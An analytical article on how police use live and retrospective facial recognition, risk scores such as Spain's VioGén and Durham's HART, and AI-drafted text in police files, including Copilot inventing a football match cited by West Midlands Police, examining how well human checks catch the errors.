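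Whether stricter rules have reduced wrongful arrests is still unclear. Three of the 14 arrests on Yu and Wessler's list were in Detroit, and none of those happened after the settlement. That is encouraging, and it fits the idea that the weaker version of the rule was not enough, since Detroit already treated matches as leads when its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. But three arrests in about four years is a small baseline, and cases can take a long time to surface, so a wrongful arrest in Detroit last year might not be known yet. Kimberlee Williams went to jail in 2021, and the ACLU made her case public in 2026.

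A proper test would compare forces with different rules and count how many of their searches led to the arrest of an innocent person. Each force would have to log every search, the candidate it chose, the other evidence it found and how the case ended. In Britain, the inspectors could not rely on forces to have recorded even that a search took place.

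## Live alerts from cameras

Police use live facial recognition to check whether anyone walking past a camera is a person they already want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began trials in 2016 and has used it routinely since 2020, mostly with cameras mounted on vans. From October 2025 to March 2026, it also tested cameras on lamp posts in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Permanent cameras were due on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

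### From the watchlist to the street

The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the Met's procedure. An officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing to an authorising officer, who must refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate. The Met allows three purposes: policing a small area where crime is high or rising fast, protecting an event or a critical site, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places nearby.

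Who police can put on a watchlist depends on why they are using the cameras. For a crime hotspot, they can list people suspected of the kinds of offence common there, suspects in any serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and some offenders under court orders or other restrictions. People in the last group may be complying and not wanted for anything, so even a correct match doesn't always give police a reason to arrest.

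Between September 2024 and May 2025, the Met's watchlists held about 15,500 people on average. Nobody could weigh the case for including each person before a deployment, so the authorising officer presumably approves categories of people rather than individuals. The judges noticed that watchlists at different deployments were sometimes exactly the same length, which suggested that police had reused some of them.

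The software converts each passing face into a set of numbers, which it compares with the watchlist to calculate similarity scores. If a score exceeds the threshold, which has been 0.64 since July 2024, officers get an alert. Otherwise the software immediately deletes the numbers and blurs the face on the officers' screens, so they see only the faces it has picked out.

A specially trained "engagement officer" then compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph. She must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused the alert, and decide whether to act. Under the Met's policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but "the general expectation" is that she will engage with the person, subject to her comparison of the images and an assessment of risk. The policy therefore favours a stop when she is unsure.

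Once an officer has stopped someone, she can ask who he is, look at his documents and check police records. Under the policy, she needs more than an alert to arrest, search or detain him; she must have further grounds of the kind the law of arrest requires. But if he doesn't cooperate and she honestly believes she must use her powers at once, she may use them first and make the checks as soon as she can. An innocent man who is angry at being stopped could easily seem uncooperative.

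Many correct alerts don't end in an arrest. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* lists five deployments between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026 that produced a total of 42 alerts. The force recorded none of the alerts as false. It made 14 arrests, took no action on another 14 alerts and recorded some other outcome for 13.

### What a few seconds allow

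An engagement officer has to decide quickly whether to act on a live alert, because a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 40 metres in half a minute and may then be round a corner or on a bus. The officer has only two pictures and a watchlist entry to judge from, whereas an investigator with a list of candidates from a retrospective search can spend days finding out where each of them was at the time of the crime.

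An officer who receives an alert can do little to check it except compare the faces, which is a weak check because the software picked the passer-by for his resemblance to the listed person. His name, date of birth or fingerprints would be much better evidence, but the officer usually has to stop him to get them. The stop therefore becomes part of the check, even when the person is innocent.

One clear advantage of a live alert over a retrospective search is that someone stopped in the street can show a driving licence straight away. After a retrospective search, Angela Lipps spent months in jail before police in North Dakota interviewed her. According to the Met's annual report, as summarised in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, police stopped six people after false alerts in the year to September 2025, spoke to each for less than five minutes and arrested none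 of them.

Fixed cameras may divide the check between more people. According to the IET, an engineering institution, the Met could monitor the camera feeds in Croydon remotely, but switched the cameras on only when officers were on the street. If one officer compares the pictures at a desk and another makes the stop, the second needs to know how confident the first was, as well as whom to stop.

### False alerts per face and per alert

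The Met's annual report gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000 faces scanned. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts.

Dividing the same ten false alerts by all alerts gives a much higher rate. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to that year's deployments. If each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1% of them were false. The real share was probably lower, since many correct alerts don't lead to an arrest.

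The false alert rate per face is the chance that the camera wrongly flags someone walking past. An officer who receives an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the alert is wrong. A tiny rate per face doesn't guarantee a low rate per alert, as a British Transport Police trial at London stations demonstrates.

| Deployments | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
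|---|---|---|
| Met, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | about 1 in 300,000 | at most about 1% |
| British Transport Police, results to June 2026 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

By June 2026 the station cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate per face was about the same as the Met's, but the share of alerts that were false was 100%. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of the trial the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

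The share of alerts that are false depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. Suppose a camera scans 300,000 faces and wrongly flags one. If it also correctly flags 99 people on the watchlist, 1% of its alerts are false. If it correctly flags only one, half are false. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, all are false. The software is equally accurate each time, but an officer who has learned to trust alerts on a busy high street could be badly misled at a quiet station.

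A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on it. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's system at a threshold of 0.6, it found about one false alert per 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 people and about one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts. The Met used 0.6 until June 2024 and raised it in two steps that July. False alerts per face then fell to about a ninth of the earlier rate. The higher threshold probably explains much of the drop, although the Met also changed its policy and moved the cameras. A higher threshold also lets more wanted people walk past unnoticed, and the annual figures on false alerts don't count those misses.

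Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met calls this a very small sample and says the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about one time in 18, and if a third were, about one time in 300. The laboratory's tests found no statistically significant racial difference in the software, according to the Met's evidence in court. But a watchlist on which Black people are overrepresented could produce the same imbalance even with unbiased software, because a Black passer-by would have more lookalikes on it.

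All these rates also depend on someone finding out whether each alert was right. If the person disappears into a crowd, nobody can be sure. Manchester's register shows this uncertainty by counting confirmed and unconfirmed alerts in separate columns.

### What observers saw in the early trials

The Met's early results were much worse. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of its trials and published an independent report in 2019. Of the 42 matches they analysed, officers rejected 16 after comparing the images. They decided to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. They checked the identities of the remaining 22 and found that 14 were the wrong person, so only eight of the 42 matches were verified as correct.

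Officers rejected more than a third of the software's matches. But when they accepted a match and were able to check it, they were wrong nearly two times in three. Fussey and Murray found that officers tended to presume they should intervene. The report also started a dispute over the error rate. Journalists put it at 81%, because 34 of the 42 matches were not verified as correct, while the Met counted errors against all the faces scanned and put it at 0.1%.

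Later deployments have been far more accurate. In the year to September 2025, police stopped six people after false alerts and made 962 arrests. The Metropolitan Police says that over a quarter of those arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

It is less clear that officers have become better at comparing the pictures. Four of that year's ten false alerts led to no stop, so officers caught at most four errors that way, and they stopped the other six people. Ten alerts are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from the software sending officers fewer wrong matches. The presumption that Fussey and Murray criticised has in effect become policy, as a "general expectation" that officers will engage.

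### Bridges and the limits of the human check

The first major British ruling on live facial recognition concerned South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's scanning of crowds in the city, and the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020. An officer had to check the match and agree with it before police stopped anyone, so the software could not cause a stop by itself, but this check did not make the scheme lawful.

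The force's policies allowed it to put people on the watchlist simply because "intelligence is required" about them, and contained no criteria for where to put the cameras. The court held that this left too much discretion to individual officers. Both choices are made before any officer sees an alert, and an officer who then compares two faces, however carefully, is not reviewing either choice.

The force had also never properly investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required. It pointed to the officer's check as a safeguard. The judges did not accept that this check met the duty, which concerned what the force did to inform itself. They added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying someone.

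Bridges won on some points, but the court rejected his argument that the cameras interfered disproportionately with his privacy. It found their effect on him negligible, since he was not on the watchlist and nobody stopped him. The system deletes data about people who don't match almost instantly, which the court called a "crucial" safeguard. This safeguard works by keeping people out of the process, since nobody has an opportunity to look at the data.

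### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station after the Met's cameras matched him to a photograph of his brother. Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. A court had issued a warrant for his brother, who was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records about his brother, and a passport photograph on his phone confirmed who he was. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that supported his legal case, says that the stop lasted over 20 minutes, that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos, and that he had shown them several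 identity documents.

The human check partly worked, because the officers suspected a mistake. But they responded by questioning Thompson further, and he had to resolve their doubt. If an officer's doubts about an alert don't shorten the stop, her judgement has less influence than the alert. The Met later paid Thompson a settlement, so no court decided whether this stop was lawful.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's director, went on to challenge the new policy the Met adopted in September 2024. They argued that it still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras. Their expert estimated that the policy allowed cameras in 85% of the Met's area, and later revised this to 62%. The Met calculated that the parts of crime hotspots where it could physically use the cameras covered only 7.6% of London.

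Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim in April 2026. They held that the percentages were irrelevant because the legal test was whether the policy allowed arbitrary decisions, not how much of the city it covered. The judges called the policy's chain of command "a far cry" from one officer's whim. The policy also limited why and where police could use the cameras and whom they could look for, and required them to assess proportionality each time.

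The ruling is much narrower than a general approval of live facial recognition. Neither claimant argued that the Met's use was disproportionate, and the judges heard no developed argument about discrimination. The judges quoted the rules on comparing images and stopping people, but did not have to decide whether officers follow those rules or how many errors they catch.

The judges also reasoned that adding people with no link to the area to a watchlist makes the cameras no more intrusive for innocent passers-by. This seems hard to reconcile with the tests they cite, which show that a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. Most passers-by would notice no difference, but more would be stopped by mistake.

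Both claimants said they planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. The government separately plans a statute on police use of the technology.

### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Cameras can also produce alerts about objects. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. A weapon-detection system made by Omnilert analysed the school's camera footage and flagged his empty crisp packet as a possible gun.

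Omnilert said its own reviewers confirmed that the image appeared to show a firearm and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team, which had the authority to overrule the software, correctly found no weapon and cancelled the alert.

But the principal had also received the alert and did not realise that the safety team had cancelled it. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who asked the local precinct for support. Several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at the student, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon and showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

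Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", and the district's superintendent also defended the system because it had raised an alert for people to review. Their account is fair up to the cancellation. After that, people kept passing on the warning in separate calls, but not the cancellation. The officers who drew their guns were responding to a report from a school principal, and had little reason to suspect that the safety team had already dismissed the alert.

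A human correction protects someone only if it reaches everyone who might act on the original alert. Marking the alert as resolved in the software doesn't inform people who heard about it by phone. The safety team could have called the principal to confirm that she knew the alert was cancelled, or the school's officer could have asked the team what it had found before he requested support. Either call would have taken perhaps a minute, but a minute is hard to spare when people believe a student has a gun, so a school needs to decide in advance who makes that call.

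## Risk scores for suspects and victims

Police also use software to estimate what people may do or suffer. An officer who doubts a live face match can ask to see a driving licence, but has no comparable way to confirm a risk score, because the score concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

Other people make most of the choices behind a risk score before it reaches an officer. Developers choose which records to use, such as past arrests or school absences, and which outcome to predict. That outcome is usually a new police report, since unreported offences leave no data. A formula turns the records into a number, cut-off points turn the number into a band such as "medium", and the force attaches a response to each band. The officer sees the band and the response, and may be able to change them.

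### How Spain rates the danger to a victim

Spain's VioGén, which the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Police had used it for more than seven million assessments by January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the ministry order with the current rules.

When a woman reports violence, the officer handling the case fills in a form about her. Its 35 questions cover matters such as the severity of the abuse and the man's access to weapons, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The officer should compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and leave as few answers as possible at "not known". VioGén then assigns one of four risk levels, and police must take the measures for that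 level and any below it.

| Level | Main police measures | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice, emergency numbers, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, work and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent surveillance of the man, request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
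| Extreme | Constant protection in person, intensive surveillance of the man | Within 72 hours |

The order says that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the computed level, but she can only raise it. This is a sensible protection for a woman whom the officer wrongly disbelieves, although the officer could still fill in the form badly.

Raising the computed level also takes more effort than accepting it. A woman at extreme risk needs guarding around the clock, and an officer who can't provide the required protection must report this to someone who can allocate more staff.

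The 2025 order took effect that June and abolished a fifth level, "not appreciated", which English-language reports usually call "negligible". The ministry admitted that the name was a poor fit, since some women rated at that level later suffered serious attacks. Police must also enter more information than before, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. For some women the change may be mostly in name, because the old rules set a 90-day reassessment for the abolished level (Molina Sánchez, *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, 2026), and a woman at the new low level without court measures gets the same 90 days.

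### What 95% agreement means

Spanish police keep the computed risk level about 95% of the time, officials told the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cites the same figure from a report by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. The BBC traces the figure to a 2014 study, so it may describe how officers used an older form more than a decade ago.

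Critics may be right that police have handed the decision to the computer, but they can't infer that from the 95%. Suppose VioGén produces 1,000 levels, 50 of them wrong, and that changing a wrong level always corrects it. Three officers each review all 1,000.

| Officer | Levels kept | Wrong levels corrected | Right levels spoiled | Wrong levels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the right 50 | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
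| Changes 50 at random | 95% | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95 on average |
| Changes none | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first two officers have the same agreement rate, but the first removes every error and the second nearly doubles the number of errors, doing worse than the officer who never changes anything. A low agreement rate would be just as uninformative, since an officer who changed 300 levels at random would do far more damage. Evaluating officers' decisions requires knowing which levels they changed and whether they were right to change them.

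That is hard to establish, because a risk level can be reasonable even if the woman is later harmed. According to the Interior Ministry, about 14% of women rated low and about 8% of those rated negligible have reported being harmed again. Some of them were surely misjudged, but a low rating still allows for some risk. Protection also makes the ratings harder to check. If an officer raises a woman's rating to high and nobody attacks her, she may have been in little danger, or police patrols may have prevented an attack. Experiments on how people take advice from machines avoid this problem by using cases with known answers.

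The evidence on VioGén's own accuracy is mixed. By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, the system had rated 55 of the women, more than half, at negligible or low risk. But about 85% of active cases in November 2024 were in the lowest-risk groups. If that share was similar in earlier years, women rated higher were roughly four times as likely to be killed, even though they got more protection. The ratings would then have helped identify women in greater danger, despite missing many of those who were killed.

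A 2017 study by ministry researchers supports this. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that the study measured VioGén's "area under the curve" at between 0.658 and 0.8, where random guessing would score 0.5. The area under the curve is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again above a randomly chosen woman who isn't.

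VioGén has never had an independent audit. Eticas offered to do one for free in 2018, but the ministry did not approve the proposal. Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, told the BBC that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system. That concern justifies restricting access to the records, but hardly justifies keeping everyone outside the ministry from checking the results. VioGén should be fairly easy to audit, since it doesn't learn from its results and its cut-off points stay fixed.

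### A murder after the lowest rating

In September 2016, a woman whom the published ruling calls Raquel reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, in Sanlúcar la Mayor. A medical report recorded a bruised eye, a swollen cheek and scratches on her neck. VioGén rated her risk at the lowest level, and a judge refused her a protection order. Her husband murdered her a month later.

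Raquel's family sought compensation from the State. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) analyses the September 2020 ruling by Spain's National Court. The family had not alleged an error by the judge, so the court considered only the police. It found that the officers had completed the assessment and informed Raquel of her rights, as the protocol required. The remaining question was whether the rating itself was inadequate.

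The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the claim, but the court preferred the reasoning of a dissent within that body. According to the dissent, the officers hadn't properly looked for witnesses, although the husband's mother had seen the assault, or investigated a report that he had once tried to kill his first wife. They also hadn't revised the rating after he burst into a council office where staff were interviewing Raquel, who became so frightened that she could barely speak.

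The court accepted that a higher rating might not have saved her, but held the State liable, and the Interior Ministry had to pay. The reasoning that Magro Servet quotes is mostly about what the officers failed to find out, and without that information even a perfect formula would have produced a poor rating. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, calls the failure a calculation error, which therefore seems too narrow. The court treated the rating as a police assessment, so the State could not avoid liability by blaming the computer.

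Later claimants may find it harder to win. Molina Sánchez explains that they usually have to prove that the failure caused the harm, even though the attacker directly caused it. She proposes compensating them for the lost chance of protection instead. If a proper assessment would have had a 40% chance of preventing a murder, the family would receive 40% of the damages.

In January 2025 another woman, Lina, went to the police in Benalmádena because her former partner had been threatening her. VioGén rated her at medium risk, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, before her 30-day police follow-up was due, she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested the former partner. The BBC quotes Isabel Espejo, a chief inspector in Málaga who was not in charge of the case, as saying that "the only guilty party is the person who killed Lina".

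That may well be true of criminal guilt, but police can owe an explanation for a rating even if they aren't guilty of a killing. Police also send the first rating to the court, where it can influence the judge's decision on an order. A different judge in Málaga told the BBC that she treats the rating as one element among several and sometimes departs from it. Researchers don't know how much the ratings influence judges in general. An officer may accept a doubtful rating because a judge will look at the case, while the judge assumes that the officer has already checked the rating.

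### Durham's custody model

British police have used scores mainly to assess people who might offend. Durham Constabulary built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Cambridge University researchers in the mid-2010s. It was meant to help custody officers decide whom to offer Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they kept to an agreement for several months.

HART combined the votes of 509 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the person's data. It used 34 pieces of information, mostly criminal history, but also age, sex and postcode. It forecast whether the person was likely to commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). People rated moderate could join Checkpoint. The designers deliberately made the model more likely to overstate someone's risk than to miss a dangerous person.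 The custody officer could overrule the forecast, but this design gave her more high ratings to question, and she would take the blame if she overruled one and the person then hurt somebody.

Critics objected to the use of social and demographic data, since using postcodes can count against people who live in poor areas. Durham had stopped using HART by 2021, citing the work needed to keep it up to date.

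### The models that Bristol withdrew

Avon and Somerset Police went much further, with at least 23 models. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess) describes two that the force developed with Bristol City Council to find children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The two models used police and council records, including school absences, mental health concerns and free school meals.

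At first, social workers mostly knew already what the scores showed. The police then wanted to cover four more council areas but failed to agree with those councils on sharing data, so they rebuilt the models with police data alone. Council staff noticed that the results got worse. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than people who had committed burglaries. Staff called the models "not fit for operational use", and the council had stopped using them by June 2023.

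The human check partly worked here, because staff noticed the errors and distrusted the scores, but it was slow and informal. One worker used to check the details for a list of 30 names, then more or less gave up because it took too long. An override rate would not record that. Staff could also reject a wrong name more easily than spot a missing one. They did notice that some exploited girls never appeared on the lists, but only because they already knew about those girls. Children at risk may have "slipped through the net", according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026).

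Gary Davies, who led the council's side of the project, says his staff never relied on the scores, so any harm was minimal. His claim is hard to test. Outside reviewers could not find the models' source code or list of variables, and neither the council nor the police seem to have kept records of the decision to stop. Avon and Somerset Police say they regularly review their models and turn them off when appropriate.

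Eticas reviewed the force's performance data for 13 models and found that most were wrong about a high proportion of the people they flagged. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people a burglary model marked as high risk went on to offend. The force says it never deployed that model. A model that is right about one person in ten could still be far better than chance at predicting a rare crime. But because the other nine would not have committed a burglary, it matters whether police respond by offering help or by sending officers to the door.

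### Attention without a decision

The Offender Management App, which the force still uses, was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that it scored known offenders from 1 to 100 on their likelihood of reoffending. According to the force's latest audit data, the app's model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not go on to offend. If 900 people were going to offend, it would correctly flag 300, miss 600 and wrongly flag another 100. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because police who watch the flagged people more closely will probably catch more of them, and each arrest then counts as a correct prediction.

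One of the people on the app is John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol. He was convicted of assault for striking an officer at a protest in 2017, although the officer conceded that it appeared to be an accident. Pegram asked in early 2024 how police were using his data, and they refused to say. Months later, after he hired solicitors, they confirmed that he was on the app. In 2025 they added that he had no risk score, because nobody had linked him to an offence in the past two years. He still doesn't know what else the app holds about him or whether it affects how officers treat him, and he is preparing a legal challenge.

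Suppose the app did give a man like Pegram a high score. A patrol might drive past his home more often, a detective might think of him first after a burglary, and an officer who had seen the score might search him when she would otherwise have let him walk on. She would have to justify the search, but probably not the attention that led to it. Nobody would have recorded a decision to watch him more closely. If he complained, each officer could truthfully say that the score was only background information.

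Accountability requires a decision that someone can explain, and with risk scores there may be no such decision. British data protection law has the same weakness, because it gives people rights over significant decisions, and a slightly higher chance of being stopped may never count as one. The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone doesn't bind British police. Asking for the model's details may not help either. The information regulator ruled in *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (ICO, July 2025) that the force had broken the law by not answering parts of a request about its reoffender model.

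Despite its faults, VioGén does better in this respect. Police must tell a woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and each level requires specific measures by set deadlines. If they fail to protect her, there is at least a rating that someone gave her on a known date. Raquel's family took hers to court. To give people like Pegram something similar, the force would have to record who looked at a score and what they did because of it.

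## AI-written text in police files

A face match or risk score in a police file is still recognisable as a computer's output, but generated text reads as an officer's own account once she has pasted it into a report and signed it. Suppose a report on a street search includes the sentence "He seemed nervous and kept touching his waistband." The officer may have seen him do it. Drafting software may have inferred it from a recording in which she told him to keep his hands still, or a language model may have added it because reports of searches often contain similar sentences. A prosecutor who reads the report can't tell which happened.

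Whether an arrest or search is lawful depends on what the officer knew and suspected at the time, and her report is often the main record of that. If software later added to her grounds, for example by writing that the man she searched seemed nervous, an unlawful search could look lawful. She might repeat the claim in court without lying, because she would probably reread the report before giving evidence and could come to remember him as nervous.

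British officers have many opportunities to use AI-written text. The government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence* lists summarising documents, transcribing witness statements and filling in forms among the tasks that AI can take over. Forces in England and Wales can use Microsoft's Copilot assistant through a national agreement, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026).

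### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police had to advise Birmingham's safety advisory group on the risks of a match in the city between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. The group helps the council decide on safety conditions for sports grounds. The force first planned for away fans to attend. It changed its position after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Nobody recorded the call. The officer who took notes by hand turned them into an email and then disposed of the handwritten notes.

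The advisory group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. On 10 October the force's gold commander, who set the strategy for the match, replied with a letter that exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the violence. Some of the letter's information came from an AI search, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Home Affairs Committee. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters any tickets.

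The decision caused a public outcry, and the group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October. For that meeting, police wrote a longer report, which stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match had taken place. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated for the government. Cooke (2026) recounts in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee from the force told his inspectors the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

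The invented match therefore can't have caused the original ban, despite what some reports suggest, though it supported the case for keeping the ban. The AI material in the letter of 10 October did come before the decision, but Cooke found that police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October. He thought the errors would still have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend.

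Anyone could have found that the West Ham claim was false by checking a fixture list. The silver commander, who ran the operational planning, prepared the report, and someone at the force's most senior level approved it. Some of its contents had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the match's intelligence commander took no part in preparing it. The advisory group did not press the police on their evidence, although what happened in Amsterdam was on the public record. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, told MPs in December that he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. Each of them may have assumed that someone earlier had checked the evidence.

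Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. A claim about an earlier Maccabi match in England fitted what the commanders already believed about the club's fans. It also included an opponent, a competition and a date, details that normally suggest someone has looked something up. The form of a chatbot's answer may have contributed too. Vagle argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that such tools present one answer as if there were nothing more to say, which leaves the user with less to compare it against.

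Copilot produced only some of the errors in the police report. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200, and the chief constable later admitted that the larger figure was a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police knew of one person who ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, but it did not identify them all. Readers of the police report could not have told which mistakes came from Copilot and which came from officers.

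### What the chief constable told Parliament

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave three explanations for the West Ham claim in six weeks. On 1 December 2025 he told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the claim came from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to the committee that it had come from Copilot. He apologised and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, based on advice.

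Cooke published his preliminary findings two days later, and the Home Secretary announced that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. Only Foster had the power to dismiss him, as the Campaign Against Antisemitism's *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police* (2026) explains. Guildford retired that month. The misuse of Copilot contributed to his decision, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police, opened an inquiry into the officers who gathered and presented the information.

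In February the committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. The use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised, and neither he nor the assistant chief constable who appeared beside him knew of it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee thought they should have briefed him. It also criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier.

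Guildford had to answer for the report and lost his job, but he couldn't explain where one of its sentences came from. A face search should leave a log entry and a list of candidates, whereas a pasted Copilot answer leaves nothing in the document to show its source. The explanation therefore depended on the person who had used Copilot coming forward.

### The allegations in Derbyshire

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into one of its officers on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. The force alleged that the officer had used AI systems "to create evidential material in a number of cases". Police Professional called the case probably the first of its kind in British criminal justice. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, said it was contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases that might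 be affected.

Irish Legal News' *England* quotes unnamed sources who say that the officer, a detective, used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to lead to a charge. He had worked on several rape investigations, and prosecutors are reviewing an undisclosed number of rape convictions.

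No court or disciplinary panel has established any of this. The detective has been suspended, but by late August police had not charged him. The investigation was still open on 22 October, according to Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026). A conviction under review is not necessarily wrong, since other evidence may be enough to support it.

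If the allegations are true, this case differs from the one in the West Midlands, where there is no evidence that anyone wanted Copilot to invent a match. A human check doesn't protect against exaggeration that the checker asked for. The victims could also suffer. If a chatbot made a woman's impact statement more dramatic than her own account of what the crime did to her, a defence lawyer could use the difference to attack her honesty, even though every important fact in her account was true.

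The IOPC is also investigating a senior Derbyshire detective's use of Copilot, apparently a separate case. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the detective allegedly entered sensitive personal information into Copilot and used it to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, but barred officers from entering operational or personal data. The detective has received a notice of possible gross misconduct, and the IOPC has made no finding.

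The allegation about justifying decisions is central to accountability. Senior detectives record why they pursued one suspect and dropped another so that a supervisor or a court can examine their reasons later. A chatbot can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision, including one the detective made on a hunch or never thought about, and the supervisor or court would then be judging reasons that nobody had when the decision was made.

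### A pause on court documents

Shortly before the Derbyshire announcement, Alex Murray, who heads the new national centre Police.AI, said that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements and other materials with AI because of concerns about reliability. He did not know of any prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne explains that evidence needs provenance, meaning that someone can establish where it came from, how police got it and why anyone should believe it. Asking a chatbot how it produced an answer doesn't help, because its explanation may be newly generated text and not a record of what it did. Thorne says a defence lawyer might ask what information the officer gave the system, what it produced, whether anyone compared each claim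 with the original evidence, and whether a complete record of the exchange exists.

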